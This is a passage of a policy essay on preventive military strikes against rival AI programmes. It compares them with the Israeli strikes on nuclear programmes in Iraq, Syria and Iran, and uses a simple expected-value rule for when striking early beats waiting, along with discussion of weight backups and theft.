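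The review says the strategy may cost more than the paper claims, since protecting infrastructure could divert money and engineers from research. It also suggests that China might mistake American hardening for preparation to break out and seize a monopoly. Backups largely avoid both problems, because a few disks cost little and are not visible from satellites. But a secret backup can deter a rival only if the rival thinks it might exist. Navies announce their missile submarines and test-fire their missiles while keeping patrol routes secret. An owner of weights could similarly announce that it has offline copies and show foreign observers that it can restore a model from one, without revealing where the others are.

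The review's main objection is that nuclear weapons are static, while AI may improve itself so fast that a country that survives the transition only postpones its own irrelevance. Backed-up weights are static too. A two-year-old warhead can still destroy a city, but if the weights' owner needs two years to replace its chips, it will restart a two-year-old model, perhaps against a rival whose models have kept improving.

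## Strikes on nuclear programmes: Iraq, Iran and the pressure to act early

A state that expects its rival's model to become impossible to destroy has a reason to attack while it still can. Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear programmes, and several times have chosen a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller describes preventive war as going to war because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. The decision therefore depends on how quickly leaders think their chances are worsening. Before striking Iraq in 1981, and again over Iran in 2011, Israeli leaders believed they had only months left to act.

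### Iraq, 1981: before the fuel went in

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Earlier attacks had only delayed the project. In 1979 saboteurs damaged parts of the reactor in a French warehouse, and in 1980 Iranian aircraft bombed the site but did little damage.

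In a statement after the attack, the Israeli government said it had acted when it did because it expected the reactor to start operating within months, perhaps as early as July. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and the government said no Israeli cabinet could have ordered such a strike. An approaching Israeli election added to the pressure, because Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that his opponents would not order the attack if they won.

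There was pressure to attack early because bombing the reactor after it was fuelled would have done more harm, though it would have wrecked the reactor just as thoroughly. Something similar could happen with AI if a data centre that trains models also starts running hospitals or power grids, since an attack would then harm many more civilians.

Osirak had not yet produced any plutonium, so Iraq had none to hide. But some highly enriched fuel that France had already delivered survived the strike. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb from its French and Soviet reactor fuel. The Gulf War stopped the work before Iraq could finish.

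Scholars disagree about whether Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq's nuclear programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear capability without a firm weapons programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much better funded one. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, particularly with foreign technicians and inspectors present. Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the man who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981 for making his job easier.

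Both sides may be partly right. The strike closed one route to a bomb, but it also seems to have made Iraq more determined to find another. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a uranium enrichment effort far larger than outsiders had realised. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with a working reactor. But an attack doesn't always drive a programme into secrecy. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, also before it started operating, and Syria is not known to have built another.

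### Iran and the zone of immunity

In late 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity". Iran was installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Fordow, a site deep inside a mountain. Barak argued that once enough of the work had moved there, an attack could no longer stop it. He told CNN in November that Iran would reach that point in about nine months.

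The deadline applied mainly to Israel. The United States had a 13.6-tonne bomb designed for deeply buried targets, so it could wait much longer, and it wanted to give sanctions and talks more time. Israel did not attack. In 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow and to keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60%.

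Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, almost 13 years after Barak's deadline. The United States joined in nine days later, dropping its largest conventional bombs on Fordow. Barak was probably right that Israel alone would struggle to destroy Fordow, but wrong that soon nobody would be able to do anything about it. A government that fears it will soon lose the ability to stop a rival's programme should therefore ask whether an ally will keep that ability for longer.

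The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, at about 42 kg each. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify where the uranium was or how much remained, though its director, Rafael Grossi, thought most of it was still at the damaged sites.

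American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to as much as two years, in a later one from the Pentagon. Analysts had to consider not only the damage to the buildings but also surviving uranium, spare centrifuges and any site that outsiders didn't know about.

In early 2026, less than nine months after the first attack, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in the campaign that led to the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres. The short interval suggests that bombing the main nuclear sites had not resolved the dispute over Iran's programme for long.

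### Uranium can be moved but not copied

Enriched uranium, like a trained model, takes a large industrial plant to produce but little space to store, so an owner with some warning can move it out of the plant. Both also need equipment to be useful. Iran would have needed working centrifuges to enrich its stock further, just as the owner of surviving weights needs chips.

But Iran has a limited amount of uranium. When it moves 40 kg from one tunnel to another, the first tunnel has 40 kg less, whereas a developer that sends a copy of its model's weights abroad still has the original. Destroying half of Iran's stock would leave it with enough uranium for about five bombs instead of ten, while a developer that lost half its copies would still have the same model.

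Inspectors also know roughly how much uranium a plant has produced, so if they find less, they know that some is missing. No such calculation can reveal a hidden copy of a model's weights.

Know-how survives the destruction of equipment in both nuclear and AI programmes. During the June 2025 attacks Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, presumably because bombing the plants would not remove what they knew. Killing experts may slow a programme, but Iran had been training nuclear engineers for decades, and AI developers have published a great deal about how they train models. Mueller notes that an attacker could also target AI researchers or intimidate the people who invest in their work.

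The strike on Osirak therefore more closely resembles an attack on an AI developer before training, when there are no weights to save. The 2025 strikes on Iran are more like attacking a developer that has already stored its weights. Iran's plants were still worth bombing, but it had already made the material that most worried its enemies.

### When attacking early beats waiting

A simple illustrative rule shows why a state faces pressure to strike early when a later strike would prevent less harm. Suppose the state isn't sure whether its rival's project is dangerous. It can strike now, or wait until it knows and strike only if the danger is real. Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous, *B* the harm that a completely successful strike would prevent, and *C* the losses from striking. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the fractions of *B* that a strike would prevent now and later.

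Striking now is worth *pd*₁*B* − *C* on average. Waiting is worth *p*(*d*₂*B* − *C*), because the state pays for a strike only if the project turns out to be dangerous. If a later strike would still be worthwhile, striking now is better when

*p*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)*B* > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is what the state loses by waiting if the danger is real, and the right side is what it wastes by striking if it isn't. With *B* = 100, *C* = 20, *d*₁ = 0.8 and *d*₂ = 0.3, striking now is better if *p* is above 0.29. If effectiveness doesn't fall, the left side is zero and waiting is better unless the state is already certain the danger is real.

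If *d*₂ is so low that a later strike would not be worthwhile, a state that waits loses the option to strike. It then does better to strike now if *pd*₁*B* is greater than *C*. The table uses whichever rule fits, with *B* at 100 and *C* at 20. The values of *d*₁ and *d*₂ are made up.

| Situation | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Strike now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partly closing window | 0.8 | 0.3 | 29% |
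| A window that stays open | 0.8 | 0.8 | Never |
| First backup made when training ends | 0.8 | 0 | 25% |
| Off-site checkpoints throughout training | 0.3 | 0 | 67% |
| An attack on chips, which stay exposed | 0.5 | 0.45 | 80% |

A developer that makes its first off-site copy at the end of training gives its rival the most reason to hurry, because an attack that could achieve a great deal before the copy is made would achieve almost nothing afterwards. If the developer sends checkpoints off-site throughout training, an early attack achieves less, so the rival loses less by waiting. If *d*₁ were below 0.2, even a state certain of the danger would have no reason to strike.

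The comparison also depends on what the attacker wants. A state that would settle for delaying its rival can usually wait for better evidence, because chips can still be attacked after training. Attacks on chip factories are an exception, since in the published simulation they work best well before the danger is clear.

Osirak needs a different version of the rule because the downside of a strike was growing while its effectiveness stayed the same. Suppose a later strike would have three times the downside but still be worthwhile. The state then does better to strike now if it thinks the chance of danger is above one in three.

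The rule also assumes that waiting brings certainty and that the state will still have time to act once it is certain. If clear evidence might never arrive, waiting is worth less than the formula implies.

### When researchers expect an attack

RAND's 2025 study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios in which the development of AGI might tempt states into preventive attacks. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that states appear more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. An earlier version of the study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), reaches the same conclusion.

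The study's four main variables are close to the terms of the rule. In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark lists them as the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The study finds the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

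Its reasons for doubt follow from the same variables. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Leaders would also have to believe they could attack without starting a general war, which might destroy their country as surely as the threat they feared.

The nuclear cases fit the finding about monopolies. Most analysts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran were meant to keep it the region's only nuclear-armed state. Unlike the trailing state, a state with the first AGI would also know from its own model that the technology worked, so it would need less evidence about its rival's project, and it might be able to use the model to plan an attack.

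That state would have to stop its rival from both training a comparable model and stealing one. A single successful theft would end the monopoly. If the rival had already hidden a copy, bombing its data centres wouldn't restore the monopoly, and the denial window would have closed without the rival training anything.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. They think preventive war would be especially likely if it were clear that a rival's leading AIs were improving themselves in an intelligence explosion. They also expect a race to make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

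They give several reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders who feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might do so again.

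Like MAIM's red line, the trigger that Rendall and colleagues consider most dangerous would probably come after the owner had stored the model's weights. A state that wanted to keep its rival from ever having a self-improving model would have to act before it had the evidence this trigger provides.

### Acting on thin evidence

In 1981 Israel knew that the reactor existed, where it was and roughly when it would start. A government judging a training run has less information. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be neither a single event nor observable. In a February 2026 paper, OpenAI describes technical uncertainty so deep that it allows incompatible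 views of what AI will mean for international security.

Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, since American projects probably won't be secure enough to prevent it. But he notes that more of China's influential figures than America's appear to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. They might therefore think an American training run harmless even if spies described it to them accurately.

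RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language summary of a study of preventive attacks on AI programmes, says uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Under the rule, uncertainty alone doesn't favour attack. A state that puts *p* at 10% should wait in every row of the table, however little it trusts its own estimate. Waiting looks dangerous when a state puts *p* fairly high and also fears losing the chance to act.

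Iraq is also the best-known case of a false alarm. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely because they believed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no active programme. Iraq's earlier secrecy had made the suspicion easier to believe. The invasion cost many times as much as the raid on Osirak, and far more than leaders had expected. A government that assumes a preventive strike will be quick and cheap may be badly wrong about *C* as well as *p*.

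CNAS advises the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the main performance thresholds, and to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. Better tracking would raise or lower *p* while there was still time to act. But if China learned of the exercise, it could take it as evidence that the United States was planning to intervene, which would be a good reason to hide its project.

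### A rival with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them, whereas the United States and China both have them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Any count of preventive strikes that leaves out cases like this will make governments look more willing to attack than they are.

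Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh everything else in the rule. Suppose nuclear war would do 2,000 units of harm, 20 times what the strike is meant to prevent, and the strike has a 2% chance of starting one. This adds 40 units of expected harm, raising *C* from 20 to 60. A later strike with *d*₂ = 0.3 is then no longer worthwhile, and an early one is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75%. If the chance of nuclear war is 3%, the expected benefit of an early strike equals *C* only when the attacker is certain of the danger.

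The result is very different if leaders think losing the AI race would be as bad as nuclear war. *B* is then 2,000, and they should strike early if *p* is above about 7%, even with a 3% risk of nuclear war. The physical facts are the same in both examples, so leaders' beliefs about how bad losing would be can matter more than how quickly the window is closing.

James Fearon argues that nuclear powers have a reason not to see losing the race that way. In his chapter of the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, he points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to force North Korea to stop its weapons programme. He expects a lead in AGI to have similar limits.

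North Korea also shows that war need not follow once the chance to stop a nuclear programme has passed. Its enemies failed to keep it from getting the bomb and have relied on deterrence since. This is dangerous, but so far it has been less destructive than a war to disarm the country would probably have been.

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, but he still worries that in a crisis, leaders on either side who already expect a war may attack out of fear that the other side is about to. Rendall and colleagues add that a hidden cyberattack could leave one side confident of winning even though its systems had already been compromised.

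### Agreeing to wait, or catching up

Waiting is more attractive if it gives diplomacy time to work. Suppose the two sides have a 40% chance of reaching an agreement that removes the danger with little loss, and the attacker can still strike later if they don't reach one. With the original values, the threshold for striking rises from 29% to 59%. The 2015 agreement with Iran was similar, though it removed only part of the danger and only for a few years. It might have lasted longer if the United States had stayed in it.

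An agreement on AI would have to limit something that inspectors could check. Rendall and colleagues call verification a central problem for restrictions on superintelligence. They expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build it on widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail. Such research would not stop either country from getting ahead, but it could reduce the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI.

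Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into protecting the project, threatening to respond, and reassuring the rival or rewarding its restraint. Backups are a form of protection, and they also make the timing of reassurance matter. A promise to share the benefits of a model, or not to use it against the rival's nuclear forces, would help most during training, when the pressure to attack the weights is greatest.

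China may not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal their research results, and then try to put the technology to better use. Under that plan, sabotage would destroy the work China hoped to copy. CNAS likewise recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first.

Stealing nuclear material was hardly an option, since a thief would have had to carry off the uranium itself. Copying weights is far easier. An attack meant to destroy the weights has to come before the owner has stored them safely, but a theft can come months later and may become easier as the owner puts the model on more servers. A state that can rely on theft therefore has much less reason to fear the end of training than one that can only destroy the weights.
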